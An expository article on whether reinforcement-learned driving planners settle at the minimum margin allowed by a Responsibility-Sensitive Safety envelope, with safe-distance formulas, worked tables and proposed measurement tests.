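# Learned driving planners and the minimum distances of a safety envelope

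## The safety envelope and the planner above it

Automated vehicles divide driving into three stages. Sensing produces a description of the road and everything on it, planning uses that description to decide on speed, braking and lane, and acting carries out the decision through the engine, brakes and steering. The component that does the planning is called the planner, or driving policy. In much current research, and in at least one commercial programme, engineers have a neural network learn the planner by trial and reward instead of writing it by hand.

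It is hard to prove anything about how such a network will behave, so developers often put a fixed rule underneath it. A rule of this kind, called a safety envelope, uses the speeds of two road users and assumptions about reaction and braking to calculate the smallest gap allowed between them at any moment, the safe distance. The best-known envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published in 2017. The margin is the actual gap minus the safe distance. It is an open question whether a reward-trained planner will keep a comfortable margin or habitually drive with a margin of zero, at the smallest gap the rule allows.

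### Training by reward

These planners are trained by reinforcement learning, which *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes as a sequence of rounds. In each round, the planner observes a state (the positions and speeds of the other vehicles), picks an action such as an acceleration, receives a numerical reward, and arrives in a new state. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to a higher total reward become more likely. After enough rounds, the network holds a policy, which is a mapping from states to actions. Unless the designers write a following distance into the reward or the list of actions, the planner learns to keep whatever gap tended to raise the total reward in training.

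Designers therefore influence the planner mainly through the reward. In the RSS paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) list what the reward may depend on: the car's position and speed relative to other cars, the difference between its actual and desired speed, whether it keeps to its route, and whether its acceleration is comfortable. Their 2016 paper gives a smaller example, in which the reward for an overtaking manoeuvre favours a smooth, completed pass and penalises staying in lane without completing it.

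Reinforcement learning involves trying bad actions, so most of it happens in simulators. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the risk of learning by interaction as a serious limit on industrial use, and reports experiments run in the MetaDrive driving simulator. Mobileye's *Driving Policy*, an older company page, also describes training in increasingly complex simulations that reward good behaviour and punish bad.

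Accidents are hard to account for in a reward because training maximises an expected value, and a rare event barely changes an average unless its penalty is enormous. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analysed a case in which ordinary outcomes score between −1 and 1 and an accident happens with probability p. The penalty r must be much larger than 1/p before avoiding accidents outweighs ordinary gains. But the variance of the total reward grows with pr², which is then also much larger than 1/p. For an accident rate of one in a million, both the penalty and the variance must be much larger than a million, and an algorithm that learns from samples has to learn despite that noise.

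Some researchers respond by keeping safety inside the training objective as a separate expected cost that must stay under a limit. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) compute one gradient for efficient driving and another for the safety constraints, then combine them into an update that reduces the conflict between the two. They report near-zero violations in multi-lane simulations. Hu and colleagues object that limits on expected cost leave the probability of an unsafe state too high for driving. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) similarly argues that neither weighted rewards nor Lagrangian methods, which add the constraint to the training loss, guarantee that the constraint holds at every moment.

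The 2016 Mobileye paper splits the driving policy into learned "Desires", which serve comfort, and a non-learned trajectory planner, which handles safety through hard constraints. The safety filter follows the same division.

Testing a planner is difficult because the planner changes the traffic it drives in. If it moves closer to the car ahead, it starts the next moment with a smaller gap; if it merges, the driver behind may brake. Mobileye, in its safety methodology, distinguishes driving policy from perception on the grounds that the vehicle's decisions affect what happens next. Replaying recorded traffic misses this effect because the recorded cars don't respond to the planner. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, warn that driving systems that look reliable under passive replay may still fail in rare but consequential cases. In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions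 feed back into the scene. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, ran six traffic scenarios ten times each in closed loop for every system they compared, with the other cars following the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula.

Closed-loop simulation also has a limit, which the RSS paper gives as a reason not to rely on it. A simulator might reproduce the accident rate of one policy almost perfectly, but a second policy might, once in a hundred million cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model that confusion. Its accuracy for the first policy therefore doesn't show that it is accurate for the second. The same caution applies to following distances measured in simulation, because the other drivers are simulated.

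### How a safety filter works

The safety filter sits between the planner and the controls. At each decision step, the planner proposes an action and the filter tests it against the envelope. If the action fails, the filter substitutes its own, usually braking; otherwise the action goes through unchanged. Each substitution is called a correction. Slides on RSS hosted on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, call this arrangement "doer-checker", in which an AI-based planner is the doer and the RSS check decides between its proposal and a prescribed response. GearBrain's *Watch Mobileye's autonomous car push through traffic as assertively as a human*, a trade-press article, describes the same two layers in Mobileye's car, where the RSS layer checks plans to overtake or switch lanes. Other papers use the terms "shield" or "override layer".

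RSS checks the car against each nearby road user separately. Each check gives an upper bound on the car's acceleration, and keeping to the lowest bound satisfies them all. This keeps the computation small however busy the road is.

A correction can last a few seconds. On one of the real test drives by Dehler and colleagues, the gap to another vehicle fell below the safe distance about 30 seconds in. The system began the prescribed response, and the situation became safe again about three and a half seconds later. Their planner was not trained with rewards, but the drives show how the envelope works in traffic. On several occasions the gap went directly from safe to dangerous, skipping the intermediate warning state that their system adds, so a planner does not fully control its margin.

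Filters also differ in whether they act during training. A developer can train the planner without the filter and block forbidden actions only once training is finished. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* notes that every action is then safe, but the planner may choose poorly among the permitted ones, because it learned the value of each action on the assumption that it could later do things the filter now blocks. The paper's method applies the restriction inside the learning update, so that the planner learns the best behaviour available under the rule.

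In either arrangement, a plain distance check passes any proposal that stays above the limit, whether by one metre or by sixty. Any preference between such proposals must come from the planner, and in a reward-trained planner it comes from the reward or from choices the designers built in.

### The longitudinal safe distance

RSS derives its following distance from a worst case in which the leading car suddenly brakes hard. The follower does not react for a short response time, during which it may be accelerating, and then brakes more gently than the leader. The safe distance is the initial gap that would leave the two cars just touching when they stop.

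Write v for the follower's speed and u for the leader's, ρ for the response time, a for the follower's greatest acceleration during it, b for the braking the follower guarantees afterwards, and B for the hardest braking the rule expects of the leader. The safe distance d is then

d = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)}

The first term is the distance the follower would travel during the response time at its initial speed, and the second is the extra distance from accelerating during that time. The third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has then reached. The last term, the leader's stopping distance, is subtracted because the leader keeps moving forward while it brakes. If the total is negative, the formula returns zero.

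The table shows four cases with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and leader braking of 8 m/s². The parameter values are illustrative. The last column gives time headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed.

| Case | Ground covered before braking (m) | Follower's braking distance (m) | Leader's stopping distance (m) | Safe distance (m) | Time headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
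| Both at 30 m/s, follower brakes at 4 m/s² | 15.3 | 120.1 | 56.3 | 79.1 | 2.6 |
| Both at 30 m/s, follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 15.3 | 80.1 | 56.3 | 39.1 | 1.3 |
| Leader at 25 m/s, follower at 30 m/s, follower brakes at 4 m/s² | 15.3 | 120.1 | 39.1 | 96.3 | 3.2 |
| Leader at 30 m/s, follower at 25 m/s, follower brakes at 4 m/s² | 12.8 | 84.5 | 56.3 | 41.0 | 1.6 |

In the first case, two cars at motorway speed need about 79 m between them, a headway of 2.6 s. That is more than the two-second rule, which Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* presents alongside the formula as what human drivers use instead of calculating. Raising the follower's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² halves the distance to about 39 m. The follower's braking distance is the largest term in every row, so the required distance depends heavily on how hard the rule assumes the follower can brake.

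The RSS paper proposes that regulators set these parameters, because each value trades soundness against usefulness. If the rule assumed that the leader could stop instantly, the leader's stopping distance would drop out of the formula, and the first case would require a gap of about 135 m, or 4.5 s. The paper rejects that extreme because normal traffic could not flow. Of the four parameters, response time is the easiest to measure, and half a second is realistic. In 500 simulation runs, Dehler and colleagues found that their driving software responded within 0.319 s in 99% of cases. For their real car they used 0.789 s, which included 0.3 s added deliberately to provoke critical situations more often. Without that addition, the response time is about 0.49 s.

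The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions. That is enough when the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower, as in all four rows. When the follower brakes harder, the cars can touch while both are still moving and then draw apart again. Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, show that the RSS distance can be too short in this case. In their example, the leader is travelling at 18 m/s and the follower is at 15 m/s and accelerating at 3 m/s². The RSS distance is too short for response times between 0.45 and 1.3 s.

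The formula errs towards caution within its proper range. Ruan and colleagues call the RSS distances "intentionally conservative". To generate near-crashes that a car could still physically avoid, they replace these distances with a limit that assumes instant reaction and the hardest possible braking. If 6 and 8 m/s² are the hardest that the two cars in the second row of the table can brake, this physical limit is about 19 m, compared with an RSS distance of 39 m. A car at zero margin would therefore touch the car ahead only if the whole assumed sequence happened, with the leader braking hard while the follower was accelerating and had yet to react.

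### Cutting in, and the proper response

The same formula applies to a lane change, but the planner's car may now be the one in front. If it moves at 25 m/s into a lane where traffic travels at 30 m/s, the car behind needs a gap of about 96 m. This is more than in steady following, because the slower car in front would stop in a shorter distance. The planner's car needs about 41 m to the car ahead of it, so the opening must be about 137 m plus the length of the planner's car. If both the planner's car and the car behind it are guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² or more, the 137 m falls to about 69 m. For the gap behind, the planner has to assume how quickly the other car will react and how hard it will brake.

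RSS defines a safe lateral distance in the same way. During the response time, both cars accelerate sideways towards each other, and then both brake sideways until their lateral speed is zero. A small gap must remain at the end to allow for the slight weaving of any moving car. A situation counts as dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. Two cars side by side on a motorway have no longitudinal distance between them, but they are safe as long as they keep enough lateral distance.

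Once a situation is dangerous, RSS prescribes a "proper response" that depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the longitudinal distance, because one car got too close to another in the same lane, the rear car must brake. It may still accelerate at up to a during the response time, but must then brake at b or more until the safe distance is restored. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped. If the lateral distance became unsafe last, because a car moved sideways into another's path, that car must stop its sideways movement, so the duty falls on the driver who cuts in. If the other party does not comply, a driver who can avoid the accident without causing a new one must do so.

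A proof by induction from these definitions shows that no collisions occur if every road user responds properly. The proof requires only the safe distance at the moment danger begins, so a larger margin adds nothing to the guarantee as long as the assumptions about braking and response hold.

### Floor or operating point

The proof covers any car that obeys the formula, whether it normally drives at the safe distance or far above it. The RSS paper treats the safe distance as a minimum that the car should normally stay well above. It says that the safety constraints are "designed for extreme cases" and that typically "we do not want to even need these constraints". Later, on sensor errors, it says that in most cases the comfort objective keeps the car "far away from the boundaries of non-safe distances", so reasonable measurement errors are unlikely to become dangerous.

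The driving policy, which the paper describes in terms of reinforcement learning, is responsible for keeping the car above that minimum distance. It chooses among roughly ten thousand "semantic" actions, which resemble a driving instructor's commands more than steering angles, such as driving two seconds behind car number 3 at that car's speed. Every 100 milliseconds the system scores the possible actions by the average reward along the trajectory each would produce, over a horizon of perhaps ten seconds, and takes the best. The following distance is therefore partly set by engineers, who chose the three distances the planner can pick from for each relevant car.

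At 30 m/s, a two-second gap is 60 m. That is more than 20 m above the safe distance if the follower brakes at 6 m/s², but 19 m below it if the follower brakes at 4 m/s². In the second case, a filter that enforces the rule would not let the car hold that gap.

The statement about comfort is also a statement of intent. The paper reports no measurements of the margins that a trained policy keeps, although its remark about measurement errors depends on them. The reward sketched in the paper includes both comfort and progress towards a desired speed, but the paper does not give their relative weights.

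Other passages in the paper and in Mobileye's publicity put more weight on using the room that the rule leaves. The paper requires that RSS permit agile driving, since an overly defensive car confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. Mobileye's *RSS explained the five rules for autonomous vehicle safety* says the separate layer enables "cautious but assertive maneuvers" within the envelope, including some that AI-based decision-making would otherwise have discarded. Mobileye therefore regards small margins as legitimate, though allowing a car to reach the limit is not the same as advising it to stay there.

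The RSS paper considers requiring every car to allow for a stationary vehicle hidden by the car ahead. At 30 m/s, with strong braking of 10 m/s², this would require a gap of 45 m, or a headway of 1.5 s. The paper rejects the idea because gaps in common motorway driving are much smaller. Yet with the cautious parameters in the table's first row, the RSS formula gives a minimum distance of 79 m, well above the gaps the paper describes as common. Under those values, a planner that tried to follow as closely as human drivers do would reach the limit whenever it had a car to follow.

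## What counts as settling at the minimum margin

A car may spend its whole journey at zero margin because its planner favours small gaps, because it is stuck in heavy traffic, or because its planner keeps accelerating towards the car ahead until the filter stops it. The gaps look the same in each case, so deciding whether a planner settles at the limit requires knowing what it proposed and what else it could have done.

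The envelope's own verdict is no help here, because it only separates safe from dangerous. Researchers have to record the margin itself.

### The definition

Boundary-riding means that a planner's margins concentrate near zero, in states where a larger gap was available, because of actions the planner itself chose. Write m for the margin at one time step and ε for the width of a narrow band above the limit. The share of boundary-riding steps is then

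S(ε) = (steps with a larger gap available, 0 ≤ m ≤ ε and no correction) / (all steps with a larger gap available)

A planner rides the boundary if S is large for a small ε, but "large" and "small" have no natural cut-offs. With both cars at 30 m/s and the follower guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance is about 39 m, so a band of ε = 2 m is 5% of that, or 0.07 s of headway. A planner that spends 80% of its free driving inside that band would count under almost any cut-off, while for one that spends 15% there, the answer depends on the cut-off chosen. Researchers should fix ε before they look at the results, since every planner would count if the band were wide enough.

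It is harder to define when a larger margin was available. A following car can usually widen the gap by slowing down. Driving 1 m/s slower than the leader for ten seconds adds ten metres. But a car may be close behind, or other drivers may fill the space as soon as it opens. One workable criterion is to count a larger margin as available if some sequence of permitted actions would have raised the margin by a stated amount within a stated time, without leaving the car behind too close. Researchers can check this in a simulator by restarting from the same moment with a gentler action, but on a real road they have to estimate it.

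### Four look-alikes

The filter can produce a margin of zero by itself. In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a cruise controller with a target speed of 22 m/s computes a force from the car's speed and the resistance to its motion, without using the gap to the car ahead. A filter then changes that force only as much as a headway rule requires, so behind a slower car the filter alone determines the gap.

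The mathematics shows where such a car ends up. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses a simple headway rule, for which the margin is

h = D − τv

where D is the gap, v is the follower's speed and τ is a headway of 1.8 s. Here h serves as a control barrier function, a quantity that is non-negative in the safe set and whose rate of fall the filter limits. The limit is dh/dt ≥ −κh, where κ is a positive constant. A controller that always requests more speed uses up the whole allowance, so dh/dt = −κh and the margin shrinks as e^(−κt). With an illustrative κ of 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 m falls below 1 m within five seconds. The controller has no preference about distance, yet it finishes at the limit.

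A human driver can also settle at the minimum margin. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes adding RSS to human-driven cars, so that the car brakes automatically whenever the driver brings it to an unsafe distance. A habitual tailgater in such a car would probably spend long stretches near the minimum distance.

In dense traffic, there may be no larger gap to choose. With guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², the merge in the earlier example needs about 69 m plus the length of the car. If every opening is 75 m long and the car is 5 m long, any merge leaves about one metre of margin to divide between front and rear. A planner that favours large gaps may still accept such an opening, because its only alternative is to stay in its lane.

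A controller may also stay at the limit because engineers designed it to. They can set the safe distance as a cruise controller's target, or write a reward that peaks there. This case is the closest to boundary-riding, because the proposals come from the planner and pass the filter, but the designers chose the result. Settling at the limit is a finding about training only if the reward is based on things like progress and comfort and does not specify the safe distance.

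The last pattern that can be mistaken for settling appears when researchers report only the smallest gap in each episode. In a ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second, a planner might stay 30 m above the limit except for one second after another driver cuts in, when the gap falls to the limit. That second is 10 of 6,000 steps, or 0.17% of the drive, but the smallest margin is zero, the same as for a planner that never left the limit. Longer episodes make this problem worse because they contain more chances for such a drop.

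### Two planners with identical gaps

Suppose two cars each follow a leader at a steady 30 m/s, where the minimum gap is 39.1 m, and both hold exactly that gap for ten minutes. Planner A proposes zero acceleration at every step, which the filter allows. Planner B proposes 2 m/s² at every step, and the filter substitutes the nearest permitted action, which is zero. The two cars look the same from the roadside. Under the definition, A is boundary-riding, provided it could have dropped back, but B is not, because the filter is clipping its proposed acceleration.

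The gaps match only because this filter makes the smallest necessary change. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this action projection. If the filter substituted firm braking instead, B would fall back, close the gap and trigger the brakes again. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) calls this oscillation chattering. A sawtooth pattern in the recorded gaps therefore suggests clipping, but a smooth trace does not rule it out.

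Training may give no reason to prefer A to B. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment, so the reward and the next state depend only on the filter's output. The filter turns A's zero and B's 2 m/s² into the same action, so both earn the same reward. The paper's main theorem assumes an ideal filter, one that prevents every failure and never alters a safe action. A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment then performs, when run through the same filter, as well as the best policy that is safe by itself. Both A and B could be optimal in this sense. A penalty on corrections would favour A.

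B may have chosen the limit too, if it trained with the filter in place. It could then have learned to propose gentle braking and gain a larger gap, but it did not, which suggests that training gave it no effective incentive to keep more room. If B trained without the filter, its zero margin is weaker evidence of a choice, since B might have settled at 20 m and the filter is merely holding it at 39 m.

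The two are still worth distinguishing because they behave differently when the filter fails. A keeps the same distance from its leader. B, accelerating at 2 m/s² towards a leader at constant speed, hits it in a little over six seconds. But while the filter works, both cars have the same room for error.

### Tests that separate the cases

If researchers raise the assumed response time from 0.5 s to 1 s, the limit in this example moves from 39.1 m to 60.1 m. They then retrain the planner and check whether its gaps also grow by 21 m. A planner that used to keep 70 m can stay there. A planner that settles at the limit moves back to the new one, but so does a planner that simply favoured 39 m, because the rule now forbids that distance. Researchers can tell these two apart by lowering the limit. If they keep the response time at 0.5 s and raise the follower's guaranteed braking to 8 m/s², the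 limit falls to 19.1 m, and a planner that settles at the limit should close up while one that favours 39 m stays where it is.

If researchers change the filter without retraining, a planner that learned to hold 39 m may keep proposing that distance, and the filter will start clipping proposals that previously needed no correction.

Changing the minimum distance and checking whether the car's gap changes with it cannot show whether a learned planner chose that gap or the safety envelope clipped its commands. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) simulates a cruise controller that seeks 22 m/s under a 1.8 s headway rule. It compares two barrier functions that both respect the car's braking limits, and the car follows more closely under the less conservative one, even though nothing in the controller is learned.

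Recording both the proposed and the executed actions separates A from B directly. Krasowski and colleagues define an intervention rate as the share of steps in an episode at which the filter altered the action. Researchers need to log corrections at every margin, because a barrier-function filter starts slowing the car's approach before it reaches the limit.

Counting corrections does not work for planners that can choose only from permitted actions (action masking), because they never propose an unsafe action and the count is always zero. For these planners, Krasowski and colleagues instead compare the size of the permitted set of actions with its size when the system is at equilibrium. In driving, recording how often the planner picks the strongest acceleration still allowed would also help.

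In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) calculated how a filter would have changed each planner's actions, but let the simulated vehicles at a four-way intersection execute the original ones. Their measure, based on the size of the corrections, was 1.3% for the best policy trained with a reward derived from barrier functions, 10.0% for the best trained with a distance penalty, and 1.9% for the best trained with a penalty on time to collision. The filter would have changed little in the first case, but this does not show how much margin the vehicles kept. The barrier-based penalty is zero whenever the safety condition holds, so the vehicles could have been driving at the limit or far above it.

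One test is to run the trained planner without the filter. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) calls an agent dependent if its return and success fall sharply once the filter is removed. In one simulated spacecraft-docking setting, success fell from 0.92 to 0.34. Dependence varied with the random seed used in training, so the test needs more than one trained planner.

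The drone simulations of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues resemble planners A and B. With the filter on, the drone's average return was 212.6 when trained with a light penalty on corrections and 210.7 with a penalty a hundred times heavier. Without the filter, the first figure fell to 11.2 and the second did not change. Return is an imperfect guide, because every version sometimes broke the constraints without the filter, so a driving study should compare the distributions of margins instead. A collapse after the filter is removed shows that the planner depended on it. But the planner is then in states it may never have met in training, so its new gaps may differ from those it would have learned without a filter.

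| Cause of the small margin | Larger limit, planner retrained | Corrections at the original limit | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-riding | Gap grows with the limit | Few | Gap stays near the old limit |
| Filter clipping a reckless planner | Gap grows with the limit | Many | Gap collapses |
| Dense traffic, cautious planner | Gap grows only if traffic leaves room | Few | Little change |
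| Controller built to track the safe distance | Gap grows with the limit | Few | Gap stays near the old limit |

The table gives idealised outcomes. The rows for boundary-riding and tracking are identical, so only the reward and the rest of the design can distinguish them. The most direct way to check whether dense traffic is the cause is to run the same planner on an emptier road.

### What a study has to report

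The basic measure is the full distribution of margins, because an average doesn't show how often the planner is at the limit. A planner that spends half its time at the limit and half 40 m above it has the same mean margin as one that always stays 20 m above it. Following, merging and the seconds after another driver cuts in need separate distributions, because the planner has a different degree of control over the gap in each.

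A study should also report the correction rate and the share of time spent within a stated band above the limit, counting only states where a larger gap was available. Correction rates are hard to compare between filters. In a simulated drone task, Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones led to far fewer interventions than projecting them onto the nearest safe action. The study should state the envelope's parameters too, because the same gap can be above the limit under one braking assumption and below it under another.

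Collision rate cannot substitute for these quantities. Because the RSS guarantee holds at zero margin, a planner that keeps exactly the minimum distance and one that keeps 40 m more may both finish with no collisions. A planner that keeps generous following distances may still collide at junctions.

Average speed is also a poor measure of settling at the minimum margin, because a car that has settled behind another travels at the leader's speed whatever the gap. Closing the gap from 79 m to 39 m once in a ten-minute drive at 30 m/s adds 40 m to the 18 km travelled, which raises the average speed by about 0.2%.

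Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, has a similar weakness. In an example from *Vision Zero*, a car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s with 3 cm between them. Its time to collision is three seconds, the same as for a car 30 m back that is closing at 10 m/s.

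## Why an optimiser ends at the limit of a constraint, and when it does not

A planner that maximises reward under a minimum-distance rule will drive at the minimum distance if four conditions hold. First, a smaller gap earns more reward. Second, the planner receives no penalty for being close while it stays within the permitted region. Third, without the rule, the planner would choose a gap smaller than the minimum. Fourth, training finds the best policy the rule permits.

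The premises overlap. If driving closer always benefited the planner and had no drawback, the planner would choose to leave no gap, which any minimum distance would forbid. But a planner can also end at the limit when driving closer has a drawback, provided the drawback is too small to keep it further back. Theory can show what follows from the premises, but whether they hold depends on the planner's reward, the traffic around it and the algorithm that trains it.

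### Active constraints and a toy case

Let R(g) be the reward per second for following at gap g, and d the safe distance. The planner has to maximise R(g) while keeping g ≥ d. The standard method attaches a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, to each metre of margin and looks for the gap at which

R′(g) + λ = 0 and λ(g − d) = 0

The second equation allows two cases. If λ is zero, the planner maximises R, as it would without the rule. If λ is positive, g must equal d, and the constraint is active. The multiplier is then −R′(d), the reward per second that the planner would gain for each metre taken off d.

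As a toy example, suppose that a planner following at a gap of g metres incurs a penalty of 0.01g + k/g per second. The first term represents whatever makes long gaps undesirable, and the second, weighted by k, represents whatever makes short gaps unpleasant or risky. The penalty is lowest where its slope, 0.01 − k/g², is zero, which gives a preferred gap of 10√k metres. The table uses two safe distances that RSS gives for a pair of cars at 30 m/s, one for guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and one for 6 m/s².

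| k | Safe distance (m) | Preferred gap (m) | Gap chosen (m) | Cost per second | Multiplier (per second, per metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 0 | 79 | 0.79 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 79 | 50 | 79 | 1.11 | 0.006 |
| 25 | 39 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 2.00 | 0 |

With k = 25, the planner's cost is lowest at a gap of 50 m, but the envelope requires at least 79 m. Every metre beyond 79 m raises the cost, so the planner stays at 79 m. With k = 100, the cost is lowest at 100 m, so the envelope has no effect, and moving its limit by a few metres in either direction changes nothing. The switch between the two cases occurs at k ≈ 62, where the cost is lowest at 79 m.

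The two middle rows describe the same planner under different envelopes. It drives at the limit under the cautious envelope but keeps 11 m of margin under the permissive one. Whether a planner settles at the limit therefore depends on both the planner and the envelope, and a stricter envelope makes it more likely.

In real driving, the limit differs with the traffic situation. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, therefore train an additional neural network to estimate a separate multiplier for each state. The multiplier is zero where the constraint has no effect, positive where the constraint blocks further improvement, and grows without bound where no policy is safe. Their example of the last case is a car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 40 m to stop, so an obstacle 30 m ahead is already too close. For a car-following planner, the multiplier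 would be zero on an empty road and might be positive behind a slow lorry, where the planner could drive at the limit.

### What a closer position earns

Steady following is a hard case for the premise that smaller gaps earn more reward, because the leader sets the follower's speed at any gap. In *Optimal Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles at Multiple Adjacent Intersections* (2020), where the rule is a fixed distance, the best acceleration for a car on the limit equals its leader's acceleration. If the rule is instead a headway of τ seconds plus a constant, differentiating it gives

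u − v = τ · dv/dt

for a leader at speed u and a follower at speed v. A follower on this limit can be faster than its leader only while it is slowing down.

If the follower closes the gap from 79 m to 39 m at 30 m/s, it arrives 1.3 seconds earlier, however long the trip. A reward for progress counts those 40 metres once, whereas the toy case applies a penalty of 0.01 per metre every second for as long as the car follows.

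The one-time gain from closing a gap can still matter to a planner with a short horizon. Suppose the planner looks ten seconds ahead and its leader is travelling at 30 m/s. Driving 2 m/s faster than the leader would take the car 320 m instead of 300 m, a gain of almost 7%. Over ten minutes, the same 20 m is a gain of only 0.1%. Most training algorithms also discount later rewards, so a metre gained now outweighs a metre given back later. Opening a gap has the opposite effect, because the car loses progress immediately. A reward for progress alone therefore pushes a car towards the limit and gives it no incentive to drop back, but the push is weak, and a modest penalty for closeness could outweigh it.

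Following more closely could provide a lasting gain if shorter gaps deter other drivers from cutting in. If a five-metre car merges into the middle of a 79 m gap, the follower is left with 37 m and has to drop back 42 m to restore its safe distance. Thirty such cut-ins an hour would set it back about 1.3 km out of 108 km, or 1.2%, which is some thirty times the one-time advance from closing up to 39 m. How much a shorter gap deters merging depends on the other drivers.

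Following closely also makes overtaking easier. A car going 5 m/s faster than its leader draws level eight seconds sooner if it starts 40 m closer, so it can use openings in the next lane that would close before a more distant car arrived. This matters on a road with frequent chances to pass, but hardly at all in a single lane.

Designers can also write the gain into the reward. In *SECRM-2D*, Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024) reward a car for driving close to the highest safe speed. They note that this amounts to minimising the gap when a slower vehicle ahead holds the car up. A planner trained on such a reward satisfies the first premise by design. For a planner rewarded only for speed and comfort, whether the premise holds depends on the traffic.

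### Where exact optimisation puts the car

Control engineers have solved some of these problems exactly for automated cars that share their positions and plans. The solutions show where a perfect optimiser would drive under a distance rule, without the uncertainty that training adds.

*Decentralized Optimal Merging Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xiao and Cassandras, 2018) calculates the best acceleration for cars approaching a merge. Each car minimises a weighted sum of its travel time and the square of its acceleration, a proxy for energy use. At every instant it must keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds times its speed, plus a constant for the length of the cars. The multiplier on this constraint is positive only while the gap is at its minimum.

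When no constraint is active, each car accelerates throughout the approach, hardest at the start, and reaches its top speed at the merging point. Two cars that enter at the same speed have identical speed profiles, shifted by the difference in their entry times, so cars that enter three seconds apart stay three seconds apart. With an entry speed of 20 m/s and a constant of 5 m, the rule requires 41 m, but the follower starts with at least 60 m. Both distances grow as the cars speed up, but the three-second gap grows faster, so the rule never becomes active even though both cars' trajectories are optimised to save time.

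A follower that enters faster than its leader has a shorter optimal travel time, so it may catch up and reach the limit. Its best trajectory then has some stretches at the limit and others free of it. Zhang and Cassandras (2019), in *Joint Time and Energy-Optimal Control of Connected Automated Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections*, find such trajectories by solving the problem without constraints, checking which constraints the solution breaks, adding those and solving again. *Decentralized Optimal Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles for Multiple Traffic Scenarios* (2020) gives the solution for a car that reaches the limit behind its leader and later leaves it.

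In *Time-Optimal Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Adjacent Intersections* (2019), a car that reaches the rear-end limit inside a road zone must move off that limit before the zone ends. This is partly by design, because the schedule gives each car an arrival time at which the limit is inactive when the car enters the next zone.

These cars reach the limit when they would otherwise close in on a slower leader, and they stay there only while that remains true. If travel time has no weight in the objective, Xiao and Cassandras's unconstrained car keeps its entry speed. By the same reasoning, a planner with a target speed of 30 m/s could spend most of its journey at the limit if it is behind a lorry at 25 m/s and cannot pass. It might rarely reach the limit in traffic that moves at its target speed.

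### What closeness costs inside the permitted region

A reward that includes comfort can penalise following closely even if it has no term for distance. If the leader slows from 30 to 25 m/s, the safe distance under the cautious envelope rises from 79 m to 96 m for a follower still at 30 m/s. A planner that was keeping exactly the safe distance is then 17 m too close, plus whatever the gap shrank while the leader slowed, and must brake at 4 m/s² or more. A planner that had kept an extra 30 m could brake more gently.

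If the planner trains with the filter in place, this braking lowers its reward, and it may learn to keep some distance from the limit. That distance depends on how often the vehicles ahead slow down and how heavily the reward weighs comfort. A planner driving close to the limit would lose less reward under a filter that makes only the smallest necessary change to each action than under one that brakes firmly. The second premise is therefore unlikely to hold perfectly in moving traffic, though the loss of reward may be too small to keep the planner off the limit.

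Collision penalties are the other obvious deterrent to following too closely. Without a filter, a planner that does so in simulation sometimes crashes, receives a penalty and learns to assign lower values to the states that led to the crash. A perfect filter prevents the crash, so the planner never receives the penalty.

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) describe this effect in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*. In their experiment, a simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, where it met a pedestrian, another car or both. Before training, the researchers calculated, for each state and action, the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision. The agent could choose only actions for which this probability exceeded 0.9999. Its reward function still contained a collision penalty, but the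 researchers observe that the constrained agent "will never receive the penalty associated to collision" and optimises only for reaching the goal faster.

The restriction on actions was enough to prevent collisions, and training made the car faster. With a single pedestrian, a car that picked permitted actions at random took 77 time steps on average to complete the turn, and the trained car took 17. With a pedestrian and another car, they took 87 and 28. Neither policy collided in 10,000 simulations of any scenario. A learner without the restriction completed the turn in 22 steps with a pedestrian and another car present, but collided in 0.96% of runs.

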